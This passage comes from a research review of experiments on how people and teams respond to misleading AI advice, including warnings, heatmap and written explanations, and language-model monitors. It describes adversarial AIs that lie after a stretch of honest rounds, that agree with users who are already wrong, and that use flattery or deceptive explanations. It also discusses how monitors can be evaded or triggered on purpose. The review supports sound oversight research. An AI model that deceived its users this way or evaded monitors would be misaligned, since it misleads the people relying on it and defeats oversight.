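Gor and colleagues found that teams gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one at a rate of 1.7% over 1,440 decisions. If this is a share of all the decisions, it amounts to about 24. The rate would be higher if it counted only the decisions on which the players started out right and an AI was wrong, so it isn't comparable with the error rates on wrong-cue trials in other studies.

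The teams also had the advantages of knowing the subject well, agreeing on their own answer first and often being able to compare two AIs that disagreed. The AIs' errors occurred naturally, so nobody had arranged for both to be wrong at the same time. Because no players worked alone with the same AIs, the experiment can't show how much of the teams' resistance came from discussion.

Misleading AIs did more harm to these teams by agreeing with them than by contradicting them. When the players started with a wrong answer, and one AI agreed with them while the other gave the right answer, they failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. The adversarial trivia AI described earlier exploited a similar weakness by agreeing with a player who was already wrong. An experiment that uses only cues that contradict the group would miss this effect.

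Discussion also has a small advantage over voting, because it can produce a right answer that no one gave at first. When neither the players nor the AIs were right at first, the team still reached the right answer in 5.5% of cases, although some of these successes might have come from a second attempt rather than from talking.

Gor and colleagues recorded the answer that the players agreed on, not each player's own opinion. If a team gave the wrong answer after its first discussion, the records don't show whether one player had the right answer and was outvoted.

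### Giving someone the job of disagreeing

A group can appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the proposed decision. This makes objecting easier because the group has asked for it. The devil's advocate can also object when nobody has noticed anything wrong.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had a language model play devil's advocate. It challenged either the recommendation of the AI advising the group or the majority's opinion, and in some versions it could also reply to the members. The researchers found some evidence that challenging the AI's recommendation helped groups rely on it more appropriately. They describe this as a potential benefit, so it needs confirmation before anyone treats an automated devil's advocate as a proven safeguard.

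The effect of an objection can depend on whether it challenges the AI or the majority. If Omar and Piet accept the red frame and Ruth doesn't, challenging the AI and challenging the majority both support her. If Omar and Piet have already rejected the frame, challenging the majority means defending the software's mistake.

An assigned dissenter also has a credibility problem. In the luggage study, the software is right on 48 bags out of 60, so if Piet has to argue against it every time, he will be wrong on four bags out of five. His teammates may stop listening before the next wrong cue. If he objects only when he has real doubts, he is doing what any ordinary screener would do.

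Dissent may also make people feel less safe to speak. Yan and colleagues' contrarian AIs had this effect, but they had no announced role, so participants may have taken their disagreement personally. A devil's advocate whose role is announced might not, but an experimenter should still ask members privately whether they felt able to object.

A fair test would have three groups of teams. The first would have no assigned dissenter. In the second, one member would have to give the best argument against the software's answer on every bag. In the third, one member would have to summarise the evidence on every bag without taking a side. The third group is needed because a dissenter also makes the team spend longer on each image, and the extra time alone might help. The experimenter should give the role to a randomly chosen member and again compare the groups on right cues as well as wrong ones.

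### Recording where the check failed

To tell the three failures apart, the experimenter needs to know what each member believed before anyone spoke. In the luggage study, each screener would answer privately before the frame appears and again just after. The team would then discuss the bag and decide, and each member would give a final private answer.

| What went wrong on bag 31 | Private answers after the frame, before discussion | What members said |
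|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw the error | All "search" | Nobody objected |
| Someone stayed silent | At least one "clear" | Nobody objected |
| An objector was overruled | At least one "clear" | Someone argued for "clear" |

The adversarial trivia experiment didn't collect a second private answer after players saw the AI's. If a player had the right answer, saw the AI contradict it and never mentioned it again, researchers can't tell whether the player still believed it but stayed silent, or had changed their mind.

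The final private answer shows whether the objector changed her mind after being overruled. If Ruth still chooses "clear" after the team has decided on "search", her teammates outvoted her without persuading her. If she now chooses "search", they persuaded her, and she may repeat the mistake with the next hairdryer.

A private "clear" doesn't prove that someone noticed the error, because with two possible answers a guess is often right. The experimenter can also ask members to type what they think the framed object is. Ruth has noticed the error if she types "hairdryer", but not if she types "don't know" and still chooses "clear". For people who chose "search", the same question helps to separate those who mistook the hairdryer for a weapon from those who recognised it but followed the software anyway.

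The study also needs a written rule for what counts as an objection, and raters should apply it to the transcripts without knowing the private answers. "Are we sure?" is weaker than "that's a hairdryer", and a team that ignores the first hasn't necessarily overruled anyone. In the flight experiment with the hijacked pilot, the weaker team's chat left it unclear whether the photographer had noticed the hijack. Private answers could have resolved this.

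The extra questions may change how the team behaves. People who have just typed "hairdryer" may be more willing to say it aloud, and people who know that the experimenter can identify their answers may try harder. The experimenter should therefore ask these questions in only a random half of the teams. If those teams catch noticeably more errors than the rest, people normally stay silent or fail to look more often than those teams' records show.

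The counts also show the most errors each remedy could prevent. Suppose 40 teams face 12 wrong cues each and give the wrong answer on 200 of the 480 occasions. On 120 of those, nobody had noticed the error. On 50, someone had noticed it but stayed silent, and on 30, the team had overruled someone who objected. If every member had to state an opinion before the discussion, that rule could prevent at most the 50 errors caused by silence, and fewer if some of those who spoke up were overruled.

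## Testing warnings, explanations and automated monitors

If nobody on a team notices that a cue is wrong, making it easier to speak up won't help. Designers have tried to help people notice by warning them that the AI makes mistakes, showing them an explanation of each answer, or having another program watch the AI.

Any of these safeguards can also make people doubt good advice. Suppose luggage-screening software gives wrong cues for 12 bags per session and correct cues for 48. If a warning helps screeners catch an extra 10% of the wrong cues, it prevents 1.2 errors per session. If it also leads them to misjudge 2.5% of the bags that the software gets right, it adds 1.2 errors, which cancels the benefit.

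### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning is meant to make people check the evidence before accepting a recommendation. Vicente and Matute tested two kinds of warning in three experiments with their tissue-sample task, in which a fictitious AI always mislabels one type of image and is later switched off.

In the first experiment, some participants received the AI's error rate or its accuracy, while the other two experiments used a general warning. Everyone read that diagnostic AI can help reduce human error, and the warned groups also read that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The third experiment added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help.

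| Experiment | What participants read | Problem images misclassified with the AI on | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people online) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people online) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
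| | General warning, AI never on | 4% | 6% |

The general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. Warned participants in the third experiment still made eight times as many errors as people who worked without the AI.

These results are compatible because each group had at most 100 people and individuals varied a great deal. Combining the two experiments gives a rough estimate that the warning cut errors by 9 percentage points while the AI was on (plausible range 1 to 16) and by 12 points after it was off (5 to 18). Even a 16-point cut would leave people making several times as many errors as they would have made alone.

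Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistake once they were working independently. They base this on the finding that unwarned participants did significantly worse than the group that never had the AI, while warned participants did not. But warned and unwarned participants didn't differ significantly from each other either. The gap between warned participants and the group without AI (15% against 6%) was significant, with a p-value of about 0.04, before a correction for multiple comparisons, so some of the AI's bias probably remained despite the warning.

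The wording of the error rate may matter, but the evidence is thin. The gap between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not significant, and Vicente and Matute cite a study by Kim and Song that found no difference between similar phrases. Participants who read "80% correct" later estimated that the AI had been wrong 35% of the time, compared with 27.3% for those who read "20% wrong". They did not follow its mistakes any less, though, and knowing how often an AI fails doesn't show people which answers to check.

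Warned and unwarned participants made equally few errors on the images that the AI labelled correctly. This is weak evidence that warnings are harmless, because the task was so easy that someone who ignored every label would still have scored almost perfectly. A fair test needs items that people often get wrong without help. Vicente and Matute mention one result that suggests warnings can do harm. Gaba and colleagues found that people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with a warning about bias.

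*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares studies by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. In one study, medical students used ChatGPT for diagnosis with or without its standard notice that it can make mistakes. The researchers measured only reliance, by recording whether the students took ChatGPT's advice. If such a notice has no effect, people may have disbelieved it, believed it but checked nothing, or checked and still got the answer wrong. Recording whether they opened the evidence, and what they thought it showed, would help to separate these explanations.

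### Explanations from a biased AI

Explanations are supposed to let people reject AI answers that rest on bad reasons. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

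According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, clinicians judged two of the nine cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, then one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the AI cases used a standard model, and three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an explanation with each prediction.

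The explanations were heatmaps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, so anyone who understood the heatmap could have seen the bias.

| | Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%), prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
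|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, which would be nearly two-thirds of the loss. The experiment therefore rules out a full recovery but not a useful partial one. The heatmaps did not make clinicians reject good advice, since clinicians using the standard model were slightly more accurate with heatmaps than without them.

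The unaided cases always came first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the changes from baseline. This doesn't undermine the comparison between clinicians with and without heatmaps, because both groups saw the cases in the same order.

Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model, but not why. A clinician who sees the collarbone highlighted has to work out that bone density indicates age, and that the model is using age as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

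Heatmaps may add little even when nobody has planted a fault. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

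Explanations in words can increase acceptance without improving judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people accepted correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations improved overall results because people accepted more of the good advice, and the paper warns against concluding that they helped anyone tell good advice from bad. If a misleading AI is wrong often enough, accepting more of its advice across the board makes results worse.

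### Explanations written to persuade

Jabbour and colleagues' heatmaps came from the model's workings. However, a language model can write a fluent argument for any answer, even if the argument is unrelated to how it reached that answer. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested such arguments in an online experiment with 589 participants, reported in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*.

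Each person rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw the AI's feedback and could then change the rating. Some participants saw only a label, true or false. Others also saw a reason, which the researchers generated by asking GPT-3, an early language model, to complete the phrase "This is true because" or "This is false because". Some of the feedback was honest, and some supported the wrong answer.

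Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings of news headlines more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers did not include this comparison in their registered plan, and it favours deception. For example, someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one.

Comparing deceptive explanations with equally wrong labels is fairer because both push people in the same direction. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the label lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. The explanations made the deception more effective, but the label alone accounted for about 70% of the total change in belief in both cases.

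Danry and colleagues also checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that the answer must be true whenever the reasons are true. Suppose the luggage software writes, "Any bag with a coil wired to a metal casing is dangerous, and this bag has one." The argument is valid, but its second claim is false. If it writes, "This bag holds a hairdryer, and hairdryers use a lot of electricity, so it is prohibited," the claims are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Ruth can reject the hairdryer argument by reasoning alone, but she has to look at the image to reject the one about the coil.

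For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower after logically invalid deceptive explanations than after valid ones (p = 0.02). For true headlines, invalid logic made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that training in logic could protect people, but these results support that only tentatively because each headline had just one deceptive explanation. The valid and invalid arguments were therefore about different headlines, some of which may have been easier to disbelieve. Writing both a valid and an invalid argument for each headline would remove that problem.

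Choosing thoughtful or knowledgeable people might not help much. Participants who did better on a test of resisting an obvious but wrong answer were not significantly less affected by the deception. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation, though people can misjudge their own knowledge.

Later experiments suggest why these arguments work. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of explanations in a study of more than 200 people. Participants reported almost as much trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations as in right answers with ordinary ones. The explanations that best preserved trust resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning suited to the subject. Gor and colleagues found that their quiz players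 relied on surface features such as quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

Being able to question the AI may make people easier to mislead. Jones and colleagues found that full conversations were much more persuasive than a bare hint that gave the supposedly correct answer. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. Arguing for the truth gave the AI little advantage.

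The clinical and headline experiments imply that an explanation is a poor safeguard against the AI that supplies it. Clinicians mostly failed to use a heatmap that exposed the fault, and a deceptive argument hides the fault and adds reasons to believe the answer. An explanation is more likely to help if it directs people to evidence they can check independently. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and people who already doubted the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

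A direct test would give every team the same wrong frame on bag 31. Some teams would see only the frame, some would also read an argument for it, and some would get an enlarged view of the hairdryer with no argument. The experimenter would repeat this on bags where the frame is right, to check whether the enlarged view also makes people disagree more with correct frames.

### A language model that watches the AI

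In *Detection of Adversarial Intent*, Musaffar and colleagues tested language models as automated monitors, which are meant to detect a misleading AI so that people don't have to. They used records of the 25 trivia teams that had an honest AI for ten rounds and an adversarial one for 15. The models received the players' chat, everyone's answers and the division of influence points, but not the questions, and had to classify the AI's behaviour as harmless or adversarial.

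| Rounds shown together | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | o3 | 82.0% correct |
| | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% correct |
| | GPT-4.1 mini | 69.4% correct |
| | GPT-4o | 51.2% correct |
| 5 | o3 | 82.4% correct |
| | GPT-4.1 | 79.4% correct |
| | GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% correct |
| | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned | 82.6% correct |
| 1 | All models without fine-tuning | Caught no attacks, raised no false alarms |
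| | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned | Caught every attack, 17.8% false alarms |

Half of the five- and ten-round samples were harmless, so guessing would score 50%. With only 50 samples in the ten-round test, a score of 82% is consistent with a true accuracy of roughly 70% to 90%. The paper's much narrower intervals, of about 1.5 points either way, probably reflect repeated runs on the same samples.

Without fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task), every model classified every round as harmless, which Musaffar and colleagues call a "benign bias". This bias is partly reasonable, because the honest AI was also wrong on a quarter of the questions, so one wrong answer is weak evidence of an attack. After fine-tuning on 50 rounds, the smaller model detected every attack but also flagged 17.8% of the harmless rounds.

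False alarms accumulate. If they are independent, the chance of at least one during ten honest rounds is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.178)¹⁰ = 0.86

A monitor that accused the AI at the first alarm would therefore wrongly accuse 86% of honest AIs within ten rounds. Waiting for three alarms would reduce this to 26%. Musaffar and colleagues got their best accuracy, about 78%, with a threshold of three, but they write that the count has to exceed the threshold. If that means four alarms, the false accusation rate would be 9%.

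Even a 26% chance of flagging an honest assistant is high if few assistants are compromised. Suppose one in 100 is compromised and the monitor always catches it. After ten rounds, the three-alarm rule would flag that assistant and about 25 honest ones. Teams would reject much good advice if they believed the alarms, and would gain nothing from the monitor if they learned to ignore them. Over 25 honest rounds, the chance of at least three false alarms rises to 85%, so a monitor used for long sessions should count only recent alarms.

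The paper contradicts itself on whether the monitoring models saw the right answers. One passage lists them among the data the models received, but according to another, the researchers withheld them. This matters because anyone who knows the right answers can detect this attack by counting the AI's wrong answers. The honest AI was wrong 25% of the time and the adversarial one about 69%, if every attack was a wrong answer. Calling an AI adversarial whenever it gets at least five out of ten answers wrong would be correct about 93% of the time, assuming independent rounds. The best model's 82% is therefore worse than a simple count if the models saw the right answers, but impressive if they had only the chat, choices and points.

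The fine-tuned model's single-round result looks like that of a model that had access to the correct answers. The AI attacked in 260 of the 625 rounds, leaving 365 harmless ones. In the 250 honest rounds, an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time would make about 63 mistakes. A program that flagged every wrong answer would therefore catch every attack and raise false alarms on about 17% of the harmless rounds, which is almost exactly what the fine-tuned model did.

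This match doesn't prove that the model worked that way. If it did, it detected wrong answers rather than hostile intent, and nearly all its false alarms would have come from the honest phase. The false-alarm rate for an honest AI would then be about 26%, and the chance of three or more false alarms in ten rounds would be about 50%. A clear statement of the model's inputs and a new test that withholds the answers would settle the question.

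The fixed order of the games is a problem here too, because a fine-tuned model could have learned signs that a game was well under way, such as players typing less. Testing it on teams that kept an honest AI throughout would show whether it had. Newer models have superseded all four that the researchers tested, so the accuracy and the benign bias may be out of date.

Nobody ran the monitor in a live team, so the results show how well it classified recordings, not whether players would have believed it or made better decisions. Like the classifier that read drone operators' brain signals, it could catch many errors and still lower a team's score by casting doubt on right answers. Musaffar and colleagues point out that an attacker could adapt to avoid detection. An attacker who wanted people to abandon a good AI could instead try to trigger the monitor.

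A monitor can also share the faults of the AI it monitors. Gor and colleagues' quiz teams had two AI advisers that could serve as checks on each other. When both gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. When the advisers disagreed and one was right, teams switched to the right answer only 45% of the time, compared with 82% when both were right. A second opinion can therefore reinforce a shared error or make people less likely to accept a correct answer.

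An experimenter could properly test a monitor by giving some live teams its real alarms, some the same number of alarms at random moments, and some no alarms. Half the teams in each group would have an honest AI for the whole session. If random alarms help as much as real ones, the benefit comes from general suspicion rather than detection. The teams with an honest AI would show how much good advice teams reject because of the alarms.

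### Trust after a repair

Once someone has repaired a compromised AI, its team needs to start using its good advice again. The evidence on whether teams do this is indirect. Fan and colleagues found that trust gradually fell as people repeatedly detected misleading explanations, and that a run of honest ones restored it. Trust in each answer depended mainly on the explanation that came with it, and little on earlier answers. This suggests that people may regain trust quickly, but it could also mean that they forget the AI's record too easily.

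Lu and colleagues' bird-identification experiment hints at slower recovery. After the attacks stopped, people who had seen the classifier fail on easy birds still agreed with it slightly less than those who had seen random failures. In these experiments the errors stopped without anyone telling participants that the AI had been compromised and then repaired. A team that hears about a repair has to decide whether to believe it. An experimenter could study that decision by exposing luggage teams to misleading software and then randomly assigning them to three groups: repaired software with an announcement of the repair, repaired software with no announcement, and faulty software with the same announcement. A fourth group, with software that never misled it, would show what full recovery looks like.

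The teams with faulty software are essential. If they accept as much advice after the announcement as the teams with repaired software, the announcement has restored trust without helping anyone judge whether the repair worked. A period of good performance doesn't show that the repair worked either, because the trivia attacker behaved honestly for ten rounds before it began to lie.

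## Judging whether the result would hold outside the laboratory

Suppose the luggage study finds that teams accept 40% of the wrong frames. An airport manager wants to know how often real screeners would miss such an error. The table lists six features of an experiment that could make the 40% figure misleading, and whether each is likely to make it too high or too low.

| In the experiment | The share of wrong answers people accept is probably |
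|---|---|
| The AI is wrong much more often than the real one | Too low |
| People have no time or no means to check | Too high for jobs where they can check |
| Nothing happens if the team is wrong | Often assumed to be too high, but the evidence is poor |
| Students or strangers replace trained teams | Too high in some studies, about right in others |
| Participants suspect a trick | Too low if they doubt the AI, too high if they assume that the experimenter will keep them safe |
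| The AI argues less well than current models, or not at all | Too low |

Nobody has measured these effects well enough to correct a result for them. A reader can still use them to judge whether a figure is more likely to be too high or too low for a particular workplace.

### When errors are rare

People miss rare things more often than common ones, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a target in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. Some of the misses are hasty key presses, and Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared in their task when people could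 correct an answer they had just given.

Hasty key presses are less likely to explain missed targets in a hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

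In an experiment on misleading AI, the rare event is a wrong answer. A screener who has seen the software get 200 bags right has little reason to look hard at the next one, but people whose AI adviser is wrong on 20% or 30% of trials see errors often enough to remember to check. Applying the prevalence effect here is partly a guess, because checking a machine's answer differs from searching a picture, but it is consistent with the finding that people over-rely more on automation that is constantly accurate.

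A laboratory experiment can therefore understate the share of software errors that screeners accept while greatly overstating the number they accept, so the manager needs both figures. Suppose that in the laboratory the software is wrong on 200 bags in 1,000 and screeners accept 40% of those errors, or 80. At the airport it is wrong on five bags in 1,000 and screeners accept 60% of those errors, or three.

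Some deployed systems make frequent errors, however. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A laboratory error rate of 30% would be too low to represent that system. Its users might also trust it too little rather than too much, since people who get about seven false alerts for every true one may start to ignore them all.

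### A staged fire

The best-known attempt to make the danger feel real suggested that people do not check more carefully when a mistake could hurt someone, contrary to the usual objection to low-stakes experiments.

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had people follow a robot in an ordinary task and then in a staged fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The 42 volunteers, mostly students, did not know the purpose of the study. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led them to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers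 opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had seen it make mistakes. Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that 37 of the 42 participants across all the trials followed it, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. That means 11 of the 16 people in the smaller exploratory trials, which tested other kinds of failure, followed the robot. Some followed it even when it directed them to a dark room blocked by furniture.

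Following the robot to the back exit may have been reasonable, since it was a way out and smoke in the hallway was a reason to avoid the front. The blocked room is a much better test of whether people accept bad guidance, but few volunteers faced it. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, which hides any effect of its earlier mistakes, because trust could have fallen a good deal without anyone refusing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the paper as calling its result "preliminary evidence".

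It's also unclear how frightened the volunteers were. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, point out that a sham emergency is hard to make convincing because people know they are in an experiment, and that someone who panicked in a convincing one could get hurt. A volunteer who suspected a drill risked nothing by following the robot, so this kind of suspicion makes people look more trusting than they are.

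Georgia Tech Research Institute contrasts the result of the fire experiment with earlier simulations, where there was no realistic emergency and people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. If realism caused the difference, low-stakes experiments underestimate how readily people follow a machine in a crisis. But the studies differed in other ways, and the fire experiment had no group that received the same directions without smoke or an alarm.

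### Other evacuations

A later experiment got almost the same result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) tested 112 unsuspecting people, alone or in groups, by setting off a smoke alarm and having a robot offer to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. They report that 95.28% followed it, which matches 101 out of 106 people, so the figure probably leaves out six participants. The summary mentions no earlier mistakes by the robot, so the study supports the finding that people follow an evacuation robot, but not that they still follow one after watching it fail.

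Alan Wagner is an author of both studies. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), he knew of only one test outside his own group's research that used a physical robot and human evacuees. In that study, by Boukas and colleagues, the robot persuaded about 12% of evacuees to follow it. The gap between 12% and 95% is too wide to treat either as the normal rate.

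Other people may be part of the explanation. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) simulated an emergency in which the robot pointed one way and a crowd of animated figures went the other. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions, so they did not follow it automatically when the crowd went elsewhere. Someone who meets a misleading machine alone may behave differently from someone who can see what colleagues are doing.

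Virtual reality offers a safer way to raise the apparent stakes. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical evacuation study in a virtual copy of the building and found that people's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot closely matched those in the physical study. The physical evacuation was also staged, so the match shows that virtual reality can replace a drill, but not how well either predicts behaviour in a fire. Wagner argues that researchers can't assume laboratory results will apply to real emergencies, and that simulations need support from experiments with real robots in real buildings.

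### Simulated drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) relied on a story to raise the stakes. They told participants they were choosing targets for a drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

Each participant made 12 decisions. For each one, they saw eight grey images of possible destinations for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with an enemy or ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. After they answered and rated their confidence, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants at the start that it could make mistakes, and they never found out whether any of their answers were right.

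| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Judging from the figures in the laboratory column, people gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones when the robot disagreed. They had some idea when they were right, but they still lost more right answers than they gained.

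The online figures are less consistent. If people had changed right and wrong answers equally often, their final accuracy would have been about 45%. Holbrook and colleagues report that people were less likely to change a right answer, which should have put accuracy above 45%, but it was 41.3%. The robot may by chance have disagreed more often with people who were right, but over some 2,500 disagreements, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The reversal rates are therefore safer to cite than the online drop in accuracy.

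Participants had almost no way of discovering that the advice was random. Even a partner that was right 90% of the time would have had about a one in six chance of disagreeing with an average laboratory participant in at least six of the 12 trials. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. People who believe their partner is better should often change their answers, so the participants' error was mostly in what they assumed about the robot. The study is therefore better evidence of how people treat an untested system when they first meet it than of how they treat tools whose record they know.

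The story evidently affected participants, who were less willing to abandon an "ally" answer than an "enemy" one. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. But people can follow a story without feeling that anything depends on them. The researchers acknowledge that the task was not particularly stressful, did not resemble military targeting and needs repeating with trained personnel. They also had no group that did the same memory task with a harmless story, such as sorting parcels, so it is unclear whether imagined deaths made people more careful, less careful or neither.

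People sound more sceptical when asked about a different kind of military decision. In *Robots in the Moral Loop* (2025), a field study of advisers on ethical dilemmas, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. People may well trust a machine to recognise a target but distrust its advice on whether to attack. However, this evidence consists of people's own explanations, which may not match their behaviour. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning also said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough.

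### Whether a careful person could have caught it

Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study had as long as they liked to think but could no longer see the symbol they needed. The drone operators in Baker and colleagues' study could still see the object but had only 2.5 seconds. Both experiments show what people do when they can't check properly, so they probably overstate the harm misleading AI cues would do in an office where someone can reopen the file.

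The bias is smaller when checking is possible but tedious. The students in Skitka's experiment had gauges that were always right and still followed more than half of the wrong instructions. A reader should therefore compare what it would have taken to catch the error in the experiment with what the same check takes at work. If a luggage screener can rotate the image with one click but has 40 passengers waiting, the laboratory result may be closer to what happens at work than it seems.

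### Trained people and suspicious ones

Experience gave the radiologists in the mammography experiment only partial protection against misleading AI cues. AI Frontiers goes further and says that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Students are not always easier to mislead than other people. Holbrook and colleagues' university sample changed its answers less often than their more varied online sample, although the students met the robot in a laboratory and the online participants saw it on a screen.

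Above all, student groups lack a history together. A real screening team has a supervisor, written procedures and colleagues who know that Ruth is usually right about electrical goods. These could help the team use her objection, but the supervisor's authority could also keep her quiet. A study of strangers could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well a real team uses objections, depending on the workplace, and its results can't show which.

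Participants who suspect the AI is meant to mislead them will check its advice more than they would at work, which makes the AI look less harmful. Others may follow it because they think the experimenter wants them to. Holbrook and colleagues tried to rule out mere obedience by showing that people who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly to justify having followed it.

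### Better arguments than the experiments used

Many of the misleading AIs in these experiments gave little or no argument. The drone operators saw a coloured marker, and the trivia players saw a bare answer. The false explanations for news headlines came from GPT-3, a model from 2020. A current model can answer an objection, such as Ruth's about the hairdryer, with a fluent and specific lie.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The study concerned political opinions and people who chatted alone, so the percentage doesn't apply to a team reading an X-ray. The results do suggest that experiments using an older model, or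 one not trained to persuade, will underestimate what a deliberate attacker could do.

Acting more human may do little to make a machine more persuasive if its arguments are no better. In the online drone experiment, people changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking, gesturing humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that only displayed text. Neither gave reasons, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a good argument.

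### Planting tests in live work

One way around all these problems is to test people at their real jobs. Airports already do this with threat image projection, in which a program inserts a picture of a fictitious gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the item, the program reveals that it was fictitious and the screener looks at the real bag again. If the screener misses it, the program reports the miss. Screeners know that these tests happen but not when. But the tests make threats seem less rare, which should reduce the prevalence effect, so they change the vigilance they measure.

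Testing reactions to AI advice in this way is harder, because a false "clear" on a real bag could let a weapon through. The airport would need to show false advice only on images of bags that staff had packed for the test. One image might show a knife that the software fails to mark, and another a hairdryer that it wrongly marks with a red frame. These bags aren't in the queue, so a wrong answer from the team wouldn't harm any passenger. A hospital could use old cases with a confirmed diagnosis, but the system would have to intercept the team's answer before it reached a patient's record or prompted treatment.

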